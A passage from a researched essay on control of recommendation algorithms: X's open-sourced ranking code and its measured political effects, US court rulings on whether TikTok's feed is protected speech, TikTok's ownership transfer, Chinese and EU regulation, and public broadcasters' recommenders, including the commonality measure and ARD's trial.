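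Filters remove some posts regardless of their score. Users control a few of these filters by blocking accounts or muting words. X controls others, including those based on labels for spam and graphic violence, and it applies stricter rules to posts from strangers than to posts from accounts a user follows. A post labeled as spam can be left out of recommendations while its author's followers still see it. The public also has a small amount of collective control through law. One filter keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections, and a comment in the code quotes the relevant Brazilian law.

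Finally, X decides what Phoenix learns from. Antipov reports, for example, that a complaint about a post affects the ranking only if the post appeared in the user's home feed, so a group can't bury a post by sharing its link and reporting it together. The data also reflects earlier decisions. If an old hand-made rule favoured paying subscribers, the data from that period will contain more reactions to their posts, even after the rule is removed from the code.

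### What the published code leaves out

The 2023 release lacked key parameters, some of the features, the trained models and the data, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The May 2026 release gave the formula, but the numerical weights were in a module that X had not published, as helloai noted in *X just open sourced its algorithm*. That release included only a miniature version of Phoenix for people to try.

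The August release was 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It contained the weights and the code for training Phoenix. X also began to offer some users a file showing which labels had limited the visibility of their posts. But *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, lists many omissions, including the instructions for the AI system that classifies posts, several of the cutoffs for deciding how severe a violation is, and the numbers that Phoenix learned in training.

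Those learned numbers matter more than they would have in 2023. Anyone who read the old code could find the boost for subscribers, because an engineer had written it down. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann says that earlier versions also revealed a preference for Musk's own posts. He considers the 2026 code less transparent than it looks. If Phoenix had learned such a preference, it would not appear in the code. Someone with the trained model could check by giving it the same post under different authors' names, but outsiders do not have the model.

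Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Staff can change the weights without installing a new version of the software, according to nisalrenuja's (2026) walkthrough of the May release. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to compare the running system with the public code, as reported in TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Outsiders can now calculate a post's score from its probabilities, but they still cannot get those probabilities for a real user, so Musk has not fulfilled his 2023 promise.

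Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that engineers would consider code changes proposed by the public, and that he would love the algorithm to be "by the public" as well as visible to it. Outsiders can therefore argue for different weights, but X still decides whether to change them.

Researchers can learn some of what the code omits by observing feeds directly. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports on 1,120 artificial accounts that its researchers ran on X during the 2024 US election. The For You feed showed more political, polarising and right-leaning content than the chronological feed. It amplified toxic posts by 80 per cent for left-leaning accounts but had no significant effect on toxic posts for right-leaning accounts. It amplified right-leaning content whatever an account's politics, which is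 hard to explain if the algorithm just gives each user more of what they agree with. Artificial accounts have no opinions to change, so measuring the feed's effect on people requires an experiment with real users.

### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers ran it without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, so it tested the older system and not Phoenix. The participants were 4,965 active users in the United States. At the start, 76 per cent used the algorithmic feed, the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological feed, which showed only posts from followed accounts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

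This design contains two experiments, one measuring the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who began on the chronological feed, and the other measuring the effect of switching it off for people who began on the algorithmic feed. The table gives both effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
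| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant except the last, and none of the effects of switching it off are. A shift of 0.12 is modest. If answers follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the middle of the group to a position more conservative than about 55 per cent of it. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage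 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

About 3,760 people were in the part of the experiment that tested switching the ranked feed off, three times as many as in the other part, so a shortage of participants does not explain the lack of an effect.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other (affective polarisation). Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes are too rigid to move in a few weeks, although researchers who re-ranked X's feed to hide or promote partisan hostility did shift polarisation. The algorithm did affect people's views on the issues of that summer, but the changes seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

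We can't tell from the experiment whether anyone at X wanted this result. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, as expected from a system that ranks by engagement. If conservative posts got stronger reactions in 2023, the formula could have favoured them without any political instruction. An earlier study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company. An operator can move public opinion even by choosing an objective that doesn't refer to politics.

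### The accounts people kept

To find out why the two switches had such different effects, Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33 and 32 per cent. The feeds differed much more in who was posting. News organisations accounted for 11.3 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed and 26.7 per cent in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27.3 and 21.5 per cent.

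Some people followed the accounts they found this way. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not switch. The whole increase in the number of activists people followed came from conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect, because people kept following the accounts they already followed.

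These new follows also changed people's chronological feeds, so switching back would not have restored the feed they had left. The researchers compared the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, after the experiment. Posts by conservative accounts were 60 per cent more common in the feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had never switched to it.

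This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. No participant switched the algorithm on and later off again, so the experiment didn't measure whether a person's opinions return to where they started. It compared people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who had kept the default. The first group was slightly older and better educated, and the results held when the researchers adjusted for these differences. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a wish to control one's own feed, which might make someone both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to losing it. A second survey of the people who switched the algorithm on, taken some months after they returned to the chronological feed, would help settle this.

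The result also changes how to read an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the switch considerably changed the political content people saw and reduced the time and attention they gave the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. That finding alone does not show that the algorithms had no political influence.

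But the Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off. Its result resembles the right-hand column of the table for X, and the left-hand column shows that an algorithm can have an effect that switching it off doesn't reveal. Meta's algorithms may therefore have changed users' views before the experiment, but the result would be the same if they had never had any effect. Facebook in 2020 also differed from X in its users, its owner and the amount of politics in its feeds, so the findings from X may not apply to it. To find out whether Meta's algorithms had changed views, researchers would need to introduce them to Facebook users who had been without them, and by 2020 there were probably few such users left.

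Experiments in which people quit a platform altogether fit the explanation better. A study that Gauthier and colleagues cite found that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. In a similar experiment during the 2020 election, quitting reduced Trump's share of participants' reported votes, though not by enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance. People who quit lose the ranking and also the accounts they followed, which they would keep if they only turned off the algorithm.

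### What an off switch restores

Users who turn off the algorithm get a feed that contains only accounts they follow, in an order they can understand. X's weights no longer determine which of those accounts they see first. This gives users personal control over future selections, and news organisations regain much of the space they had lost.

Turning off the algorithm does not undo its past selections. Users keep their list of followed accounts and the opinions they formed while it was on. As with Spotify's autoplay, they also can't opt out of the feed's effects on everyone else. Their friends will still discuss what For You promotes, and authors will still write posts to suit it.

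Phoenix may make this kind of persistence stronger or weaker, but nobody has repeated the experiment. The bonus for friends' posts and the discount on strangers' posts should both slow the discovery of new accounts. But the 2026 formula directly rewards posts that are likely to make a user follow the author, weighting a follow eight times as heavily as a like. Once the user follows the author, the author's original posts are exempt from the discount and go through fewer filters. Following one account can therefore affect a person's feed for years, whichever setting they use.

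If the first weeks with an algorithm have the most lasting effect, the default feed matters more than the option to switch. Someone who gets the For You feed from their first day on X builds their list of accounts with its help, and has no earlier list to go back to. X could start new users on the chronological feed, but it would be empty until they found people to follow.

X could also record which follows began with a recommended post and let users review them later. This would help people undo more than an off switch does, but some of those accounts would have helped form the opinions people used to judge them.

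## TikTok: courts and governments ask whose choices a feed expresses

At X, people choose the weights in a formula, and a model's predictions determine most of the rest. American courts must now decide whether a company that selects posts this way is expressing anything. If it is, the First Amendment protects the feed as speech and governments have little power to change it; otherwise, lawmakers can regulate it more like any other product. Much of the dispute concerns TikTok, the short-video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. About 200 million Americans use it, according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. Its main feed, called "For You" like X's, picks videos for each person based on their past behaviour on the app.

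### Curation as speech

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large platforms could remove, demote or label posts. Texas's law barred platforms from doing so because of a post's viewpoint, and its sponsor accused them of silencing conservatives. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), sent both cases back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the laws covered. But a majority explained why Texas was likely to lose over feeds such as Facebook's.

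Justice Elena Kagan, writing for that majority, compared these feeds to a newspaper's opinion page, whose editors express something by choosing which of other people's articles to print. Facebook's and YouTube's software applies the companies' written standards about which posts they disfavour. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of what it classed as hate speech in one quarter of 2021. Kagan concluded that companies make expressive choices when they use such standards to select and order posts, even if they accept nearly everything else.

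This reasoning limits what a public can do through its laws. Texas could not change the mix of opinions in a feed just because it wanted a better balance, but states may still regulate for other reasons. For example, the Court had once accepted rules that made cable companies carry local broadcasters, because the aim was to preserve local television for households without cable.

In a footnote to the decision, Kagan wrote that the Court was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any independent standards for content. Several later rulings about TikTok's feed rely on that footnote.

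### When a company hands over the choice

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion but wrote separately about delegating choices to software. If people decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and build an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects their decision even if the software does most of the deleting. She was less sure about software that shows people whatever it predicts they will like, or about owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful posts. She asked whether a person with free-speech rights has chosen to exclude an opinion if a language model decides what counts as hateful.

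Barrett did not answer, and her two cases are doubtful for different reasons. Nobody judges the content in the predictive feed. The AI tool does evaluate it, perhaps in great detail, but the owners might disagree with its decisions if they read them. A more sensitive system would therefore not necessarily restore human judgement to a feed. A lot depends on how much interpretation the instruction requires. "Remove hateful posts" requires far more than "remove posts that support this candidate".

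Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, was more doubtful. He calculated that Facebook and YouTube each produce about 1.3 billion times as much data a day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains. No person could review more than a tiny fraction of it, and he noted that even the programmers of AI models often don't understand the models' decisions.

The main reply is that designing and deploying a system is itself an expressive choice. *TikTok After Moody*, a note by the Harvard law student Alexander Zhao, quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who argues that algorithms further human goals because people programmed them to maximise engagement. This is plainly at least partly right, since somebody at X decided that a predicted reply should count ten times as much as a predicted like.

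Zhao objects that the same argument would make a chronological feed expressive. A company chooses to list the newest posts first and could call that a message about relevance, yet Alito gave chronological order as an example of arranging other people's speech without expressing anything. A bookseller who fills the window with favourites gives an opinion of those books, while one who shelves novels alphabetically only decides how to arrange the shop. TikTok, as its critics describe it, is like a bookseller who hands each customer whatever similar customers bought. The bookseller chose that policy and is responsible for its results, but the selection doesn't express the bookseller's taste.

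Another scholar, Stuart Benjamin, points out that cable companies chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted, and the Supreme Court protected those choices. Zhao answers that a person who picks a popular channel can't help judging its subject and quality too, and that the choice is human however the person made it. This answer is less convincing, because a manager who added channels strictly by audience figures would be doing much the same as the software. It seems odd for the Constitution to protect the manager's list only because a person compiled it.

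### How Illinois describes the feed

After *Moody*, a contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy complained that Barrett had described an algorithm that nobody was putting forward. Illinois put one forward three months later, in October 2024, when it sued TikTok on the same day as 13 other attorneys general. In *Raoul, Bipartisan Coalition Allege TikTok Targets Youth with Addictive Features* (2024), the Illinois Attorney General's Office accused the company of exploiting young people's psychological vulnerabilities to hold their attention and sell advertising, and of misleading the public about safety. The state wants financial penalties and a court order against the conduct.

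Illinois expected TikTok to claim that its recommendations were protected speech, so its lawyers dealt with this in the complaint. As Zhao reports it, they make two factual claims about the recommender:

- Its objective is engagement, whatever the videos are about.
- It learns only from interactions, such as views, likes, shares and comments, and gives no weight to features of the videos themselves, such as subject or length.

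Zhao compares the videos in such a system to dark matter, which can only be detected by its influence on the matter around it. Software that relied on collaborative filtering alone could fill a viewer's evening with bagpipe videos without any information that they contain bagpipes, so the videos would appear to follow a theme that nobody had chosen.

If Illinois is right about the facts, TikTok's software is designed only to keep people watching, which weakens the company's claim to be an editor. Such software doesn't carry out a view about what deserves an audience, as it would if the company had told it to favour accurate news or unknown musicians. A company can therefore control a feed completely and still have trouble showing that the feed expresses its judgement.

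The claim that TikTok's feed responds only to users' behaviour is open to dispute. TikTok's 2020 public explanation of the feed lists captions, sounds and hashtags among the information its recommender uses. *Forbes* reported in January 2023 that TikTok employees could also push chosen videos into people's feeds, a practice known inside the company as "heating". Evidence like this could help TikTok challenge the claim, but the company might be reluctant to prove in court how often its staff override the algorithm.

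Zhao thinks courts should ask whether a recommender uses features of the videos. That test is clear, but a platform could easily satisfy it without exercising any judgement. TikTok could do so by adding each video's length to the data, although there is very little editorial judgement in preferring 40-second videos. An operator can also heavily influence a feed without using features, by changing how much a share counts relative to a like in the recommender's objective. That objective seems a better guide than the inputs to whether anyone is acting as an editor.

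Another difficulty is that every large platform removes some material under its own standards. The law professors Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao cites, therefore think that the number of feeds of the type Kagan set aside is "probably close to nil". Zhao replies that removal and ranking are separate steps, so a company can apply standards when it removes posts but not when it ranks them. That fits the general design of recommenders, but X's spam labels can keep a post out of recommendations without deleting it, so the two steps are not always clearly separate.

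In June 2025 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that *Moody* had "explicitly excluded" this type of claim. Judges at that stage assume that the facts a plaintiff alleges are true, so the ruling lets Illinois try to prove its description of the feed at trial but does not confirm it.

### The user as editor

By Zhao's count, at least ten attorneys general have defeated TikTok's attempts to dismiss their cases. Several judges attributed the choices in a feed to the user. A New York judge said the state's complaint concerned "the editorial choices of the user", not the company's. In North Carolina, TikTok's *Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim* (2025) called the company's publishing "inherently expressive". The judge there found that the algorithm, as the state described it, "simply bows to user preferences and propensities", according to LexBlog. TikTok has asked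 the state's highest court to take the case.

Carolina Journal's *TikTok asks top NC court to take up state's lawsuit* reports that the same North Carolina judge summarised the state's claim that TikTok is addictive to minors much as roulette is to gamblers. A feed can both follow its users' preferences and be hard for them to stop watching only if "preference" means whatever a person does next. Someone may watch 30 videos and wish they had stopped after five, but software that learns from viewing alone will record all 30 as successes.

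Other judges avoided the question by focusing on design. A Minnesota judge wrote that the state was suing over harmfully designed features, not "the specific content" on the app, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok* (2026). Endless scrolling, for example, could keep a child awake whatever the videos were about. A Massachusetts judge let similar claims proceed in May 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *TikTok Ruled Not Immune From Massachusetts’ Addiction Claims*, 2026).

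TikTok has also won some of these arguments. An Oregon judge allowed claims that the company had misled users but dismissed others, including one about its failure to moderate content properly (MLex, *Some claims against TikTok in consumer-protection case can proceed, Oregon judge says*, 2025). In December 2025 a federal judge dismissed a separate suit because the alleged harms came from protected decisions about moderation, according to King & Spalding, which represented TikTok. The company's defence seems to be stronger when a claim rests more directly on its failure to remove particular videos.

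### A mirror, according to a court in California

The most detailed test so far comes from California. A 2024 law there forbids companies to give children what it calls "addictive" feeds, which are based on information about the children or their devices, unless a parent consents. The companies call these feeds "personalized". A trade association challenged the law and mostly failed. Judge Ryan Nelson (2025), writing for the federal appeals court in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, held that some personalised feeds may be expressive, but that courts need the facts about each one. TikTok, Meta and YouTube therefore filed separate challenges that described how their own feeds work.

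Judge Edward Davila (2026) ruled against all three companies in August 2026 in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. Each had said that its feed conveyed a message. TikTok said its message was that the videos fitted its values and that "we think you will find it informative and/or entertaining". Davila replied that the companies rely on software to predict what will keep people engaged, and so do not themselves decide what is interesting. He called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

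The companies also argued that design is a choice, because their employees build and monitor the recommenders and people decided to make engagement the objective. Davila was not persuaded. His ruling is preliminary and means only that the companies had not shown they were likely to win. Still, it applies the idea in Kagan's footnote to TikTok's real feed, using evidence that TikTok supplied.

"Mirror" is a misleading description of what feeds do to people. In the experiment on X, seven weeks with the algorithm moved some people's political opinions and changed whom they followed, which a mirror doesn't do. This doesn't make the ruling wrong, because a feed can have no message and still influence people, as a casino influences gamblers without expressing a view.

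The California law also shows that a public can restrict a recommender's inputs without choosing content. It takes away information about the child but leaves the recommender's objective to TikTok. Parents can restore the personalised feed, with a default limit of an hour a day. California had also tried to stop platforms from showing children how many likes a post had received. Music Lab's results suggest that hiding such counts could make popularity less self-reinforcing. But Nelson's court found that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional, because it regulated what platforms could tell children and the state had less restrictive ways to protect their mental health.

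### A new owner for TikTok's recommender

While the states were suing over the feed's design, federal officials feared that China could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance, its Chinese owner, gave up control of it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, citing the risk to Americans' data. President Donald Trump then declined to enforce it until a sale was ready.

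Besides a change of shareholders, the law required the president to determine that the sale would end any operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm. A new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over in January 2026. The fullest official account of the venture is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch. The table combines that opinion with a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee.

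| Role | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Managing investors | Silver Lake, Oracle and MGX, with 45 per cent between them |
| ByteDance's share | 19.9 per cent |
| Board | Majority American |
| Retraining and updating the recommender | The joint venture, on American users' data |
| Storing the data | Oracle, in a secure US cloud |
| Auditing privacy and cybersecurity | Outside American experts whom the joint venture retains |
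| Representing the government in the agreement | The Attorney General |

ByteDance kept a role in TikTok's American business. Reuters had reported in September 2025 that it would keep the business operations but give up control of data, content and the algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded that American interests wholly control the joint venture, although MGX is based in Abu Dhabi. It also reasoned that ByteDance could no longer count as the app's developer, because the joint venture was revising the app's most important software.

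The office took its facts about these operations from a letter by the joint venture's general counsel, so its opinion is not an independent inspection. Investors in TikTok's competitors, who sued in March 2026, give a different account. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) alleges that the deal lets ByteDance continue a deep "operational relationship" with the American business and push propaganda to its users. These allegations are unproven, and the investors have a financial interest in the outcome. Someone would have to examine the running system to decide who is right, much as outsiders would have to at X.

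Retraining the recommender on American data will change its predictions but can leave its objective the same. The Office of Legal Counsel discusses ownership, data and security, but not whether the new owners have changed what the recommender is designed to increase. The experts check for leaks and weaknesses, and those checks would not show whether the feed was narrowing anyone's taste. If Illinois has described the old feed correctly, a secure American version could still have every fault the state complains of.

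The transfer may even make the feed harder to regulate. Barrett noted in *Moody* that foreign companies located abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a foreign owner's control over a platform's policies might weaken the platform's First Amendment defence. A company with a majority-American board largely avoids this problem.

In *Rescission of M-23-13*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2026), allowed TikTok back on government devices on 10 August 2026, judging that the change of owner had removed the danger. In a *Complaint* (2026) dated the same day, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General began a case against ByteDance and the joint venture that now owns TikTok.

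### What China and the European Union require

China regulates recommendation algorithms directly, regardless of who owns the company. Its Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect in March 2022. They apply only in mainland China, where ByteDance runs a separate app called Douyin, so they do not govern TikTok's American feed. They require companies to uphold "mainstream" values and to prominently display content that fits those values, for instance on opening screens and in lists of popular topics. Companies must also be able to intervene in recommendations by hand. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its operator must register the algorithm with the authorities and assess its security.

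The same rules also protect users. Companies may not design algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. They must explain the basic principles of their recommendations and let people turn off personalised recommendation and delete the labels that describe their interests. On paper, Douyin users have kinds of personal control that no general federal law gives TikTok users in the United States.

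China's approach is close to the reverse of Kagan's. She would not let Texas adjust a feed to suit its idea of a good balance, while the Chinese provisions require platforms to promote what the state considers good content. The provisions also show that giving a recommender a broader objective does not necessarily give the public more say. A recommender that promotes approved values as well as engagement takes more into account than one that only counts viewing time. But state control is collective control only to the extent that the public controls the state, and people in China who disagree with the approved values have no independent court or free election through which to change them.

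China has also claimed some control over the technology's transfer abroad. In 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. Both governments thus treated the recommender as too important to leave entirely to ByteDance.

The European Union regulates recommenders without prescribing values or demanding a new owner. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommenders use and any options people have to change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including TikTok, must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. Every year, these large platforms must assess the serious risks their recommenders create, take steps to reduce them and pay for an independent audit. Approved researchers can request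 data to study these risks, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

These duties could produce some of the evidence missing in the American cases. An auditor with access to TikTok's recommender could check whether it ignores captions and subjects, which a judge in Illinois has so far had to assume. American companies often argue that explaining their decisions would be too great a burden. In *Moody*, Alito doubted this, writing that "the sky has not fallen" even though platforms already make similar disclosures under the European law.

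The weakness of the European approach is that the company still chooses the feed's objective and is the first to assess its risks. The law lists the kinds of risk that companies must consider, including harm to elections, children, public health and media pluralism, but not a loss of variety in music or other arts. A feed that made millions of people's tastes more alike could pass its audit if it caused none of the listed harms.

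### Firm control, out of the public's reach

None of these governments found a recommender that had escaped human control. People with authority over a feed can change it quickly and in detail. The joint venture can retrain TikTok's algorithm, its board can replace the managers, and officials in Washington had the power to force a change of owner. Chinese regulators can require a company to promote one kind of video over another.

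The people who watch the feed have much less authority over it. American viewers did not choose the joint venture's investors, and they cannot vote on whether the recommender should optimize for viewing time or something else. Closing the app changes only what they see. Their elected attorneys general can sue, which is a form of collective control, but only over a legal wrong such as deception or harm to children.

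People in Illinois could decide, without accusing TikTok of harming anyone, that they wanted a feed with more local music and less imitation of last week's hits. But a law to get them one would require the company to prefer certain content, and TikTok would have a much stronger defense against it than against the present lawsuit. The narrowness that weakens TikTok's claim to be an editor may let a state limit how the feed works, but it doesn't let the state's residents choose what the feed favors.

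## Public broadcasters: recommendation under a cultural mandate

People in Britain and Germany have some say over what their public broadcasters promote, whereas people in Illinois can't choose what TikTok's feed promotes. A public broadcaster is a media organisation, usually publicly funded, with legal duties to the whole population. In a democracy, it is supposed to make its programmes independently of the government. The BBC in Britain and ARD and ZDF in Germany now use recommenders on their streaming services, so they have to express those duties in a form that software can follow.

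### Duties to people who never subscribed

Spotify owes nothing to people who don't use it, and it can serve each subscriber without regard to the others. A public broadcaster has wider duties:

- Universality means that everyone can use the service and find a full range of programmes on it, from news to comedy.
- Diversity means that the programmes come from many kinds of people and serve minorities as well as majorities.
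- Shared experience means that people with little else in common sometimes watch or hear the same things.
- Support for local work means giving domestic artists an audience that the market might not.

These duties can justify choices that would make little sense for a company seeking the largest audience. In the late 1990s the BBC questioned why it should run a pop station when commercial stations already played the hits. It adopted a policy called "New Music First", under which Radio 1 would play unfamiliar genres and support new British acts. By contrast, the media professional Nicole Klassen says in Davidson (2021), *Recommendation algorithms could contribute to inequality*, that Taylor Swift gets more radio airplay in Africa than most local artists, and that radio belongs to those with money unless a country enforces a quota.

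The BBC's duties are set out in a Royal Charter that expires at the end of 2027. Ministers draft the charter, but the public can comment and legislators can object. A government consultation on the next charter drew more than 110,000 responses, according to British Broadcasting Challenge's *BBC Charter Review*. The government has proposed giving the BBC a new purpose, driving economic growth. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee responded that it saw no obvious benefit in the change, which could distort which programmes the BBC commissions, according to UK Parliament's *Time for a “bold, confident and unapologetic” approach* (2026).

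Politicians can also narrow a mandate. *Behind the Screen* (Benest, Birchall and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Media Act 2024 removed the arts, international issues and religion from the public service remit of British broadcasters.

### Recommending to a public

The anthropologist Georgina Born, who spent two years observing the BBC from inside, and the computer scientist Fernando Diaz want both commercial and public recommenders to adopt some of these principles. They object to the assumption that a service should treat each listener separately. They use "public" to mean a group of people who know they have heard the same things and can talk about them. Software could give a million people the same song without any of them knowing that others had heard it, because each would find it in a playlist presented as a personal selection. Born and Diaz therefore want interfaces to show listeners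 which music they share.

They also want services to help people's tastes develop. They draw on the literary theorist Hans Robert Jauss, who argued that audiences approach a work with expectations from its genre and that the best new works go beyond those expectations.

Born and Diaz would give human editors a large role, provided the editors answer to "value communities", their term for the people who know a kind of music well and argue about it. A jazz editor would bring the judgements of musicians and fans into the system, including their disagreements. Born and Diaz would also like public catalogues alongside the commercial ones, because a recommender can only choose from what its operator has licensed. The BBC began something similar in the 2000s with its Creative Archive, which was meant to release old recordings for free non-profit reuse.

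This provides an institution that could be responsible for cultural democracy in Gingerich's sense. Most of the proposal is still a research programme, but one part is already defined precisely enough to calculate.

### The commonality measure

Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content*, a paper that Born co-wrote, ask how likely it is that every user becomes familiar with a category of work that editors want to promote. For one category, they define commonality as:

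*C* = ∏ᵤ *p*(*F*ᵤ | *π*ᵤ), where *p*(*F*ᵤ | *π*ᵤ) = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) × *R*(*π*ᵤ, *i*)

Here *π*ᵤ is the ranked list that user *u* receives, and *F*ᵤ is the event that the user becomes familiar with the category. *R*(*π*ᵤ, *i*) is the share of the category's works that appear in the first *i* places, and *p*(*i*) is the chance that the user stops looking at place *i*. The symbol ∏ means multiplying all users' familiarity scores together.

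Suppose the category contains two West African films, and half of the remaining viewers stop at each place in a long list. Everyone sees the first item, half see the second, a quarter see the third, and so on. A viewer's familiarity score is then the average of their chances of reaching the two films. A personalised service puts the films first and second for Ana, who already likes such films, but fourth and fifth for Ben and Chloe. Another service puts them second and fourth for everyone.

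| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised lists | 0.750 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.313 | 0.007 |
| Same places for all | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0.031 |

The average is the same in both rows, but commonality is more than four times as high in the second. When the scores are multiplied, Ana's high score can't make up for the low scores of the other two.

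The same property makes the measure severe, because one user with a score of zero makes the whole result zero. Even if each of 6,040 users had a 99 per cent chance of becoming familiar with a category, the chance that all of them would is less than one in a trillion trillion. The measure is therefore useful for comparing systems that serve the same audience, but a single score means little on its own.

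The word "familiar" also overstates what the formula measures, which is whether works were placed where people would probably see them. People can count as familiar without watching anything or being shown the same film. If Ana's list began with one of the two films and Ben's with the other, their scores could be equal, though they would have no film to discuss.

Ferraro and colleagues tested more than twenty recommendation methods on a million film ratings, using categories such as films by women and films from particular regions. The method that best predicted what people liked had very low commonality, and random selection scored much higher. This suggested a conflict between pleasing individuals and giving them something in common. But the longer study, *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), added music and books, and found that the relation between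 accuracy and commonality was weak for films and close to zero for books. For music, the more accurate methods tended to have higher commonality.

They also tried mixing promoted works into personalised lists. The software filled each place in a list from one source or the other, with odds that an operator could set. Adding more promoted works raised commonality and gradually lowered accuracy, so an operator could decide how much accuracy to give up. They calculated these results from old ratings, and no viewer received the mixed lists.

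### What ARD's viewers did

ARD has tested recommenders on real viewers, though it did not measure commonality. Its video service, ARD Mediathek, reaches about 2.7 million people a day and combines editors' selections with automated ones. For two weeks in spring 2025, ARD randomly divided 109,318 registered users into five groups and gave each group a different kind of recommendation. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, report the results:

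| Source of recommendations | Clicked | Share of programme played | Share of catalogue recommended | From the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 80.8% |
| Similar programmes | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 79.4% |

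The three personalised methods learned from what people had watched. ARD applied its mandate through rules that removed unsuitable items, such as news more than 48 hours old, and through the public-value measures it used to judge the results. The oldest and simplest method, which looks for programmes with similar audiences, led people to play the most of each programme. Among the personalised methods, it also recommended the largest part of the catalogue and favoured hits the least. At least among these three, ARD didn't have to choose between engagement and those two public goals. However, the simple method's lists were slightly less varied than those of the other two, and the editors' list was more varied than any personalised one.

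The editors did badly on most of the other measures, but the test put them at a disadvantage. Their list stayed the same for two weeks, and everyone in their group received random selections from it. The list was also meant to suit a large part of the audience, which partly explains why nearly everything on it was popular.

The catalogue figures also don't measure shared experience. If ARD showed each programme to exactly one person, it would recommend 100 per cent of its catalogue, but no two viewers would have a programme in common. Of the five, the editors' selection, at 3.6 per cent of the catalogue, may have given viewers the most to talk about with each other the next day.

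Born and Diaz rely on editors to protect diversity, but a related study gives some reason to doubt that approach. In *Let Me Entertain You* (2025), De Zoeten, Hauck and colleagues sorted programmes on one of Germany's largest public platforms into the four kinds named in its regulations: education, information, culture and entertainment. Editors favoured entertainment, the algorithms favoured both education and entertainment, and neither favoured culture. The researchers recommend testing greater use of algorithms. However, these editors did not answer to value communities as Born and Diaz propose, so the finding is stronger evidence against present practice than against the proposal.

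### An iPlayer account that followed the homepage

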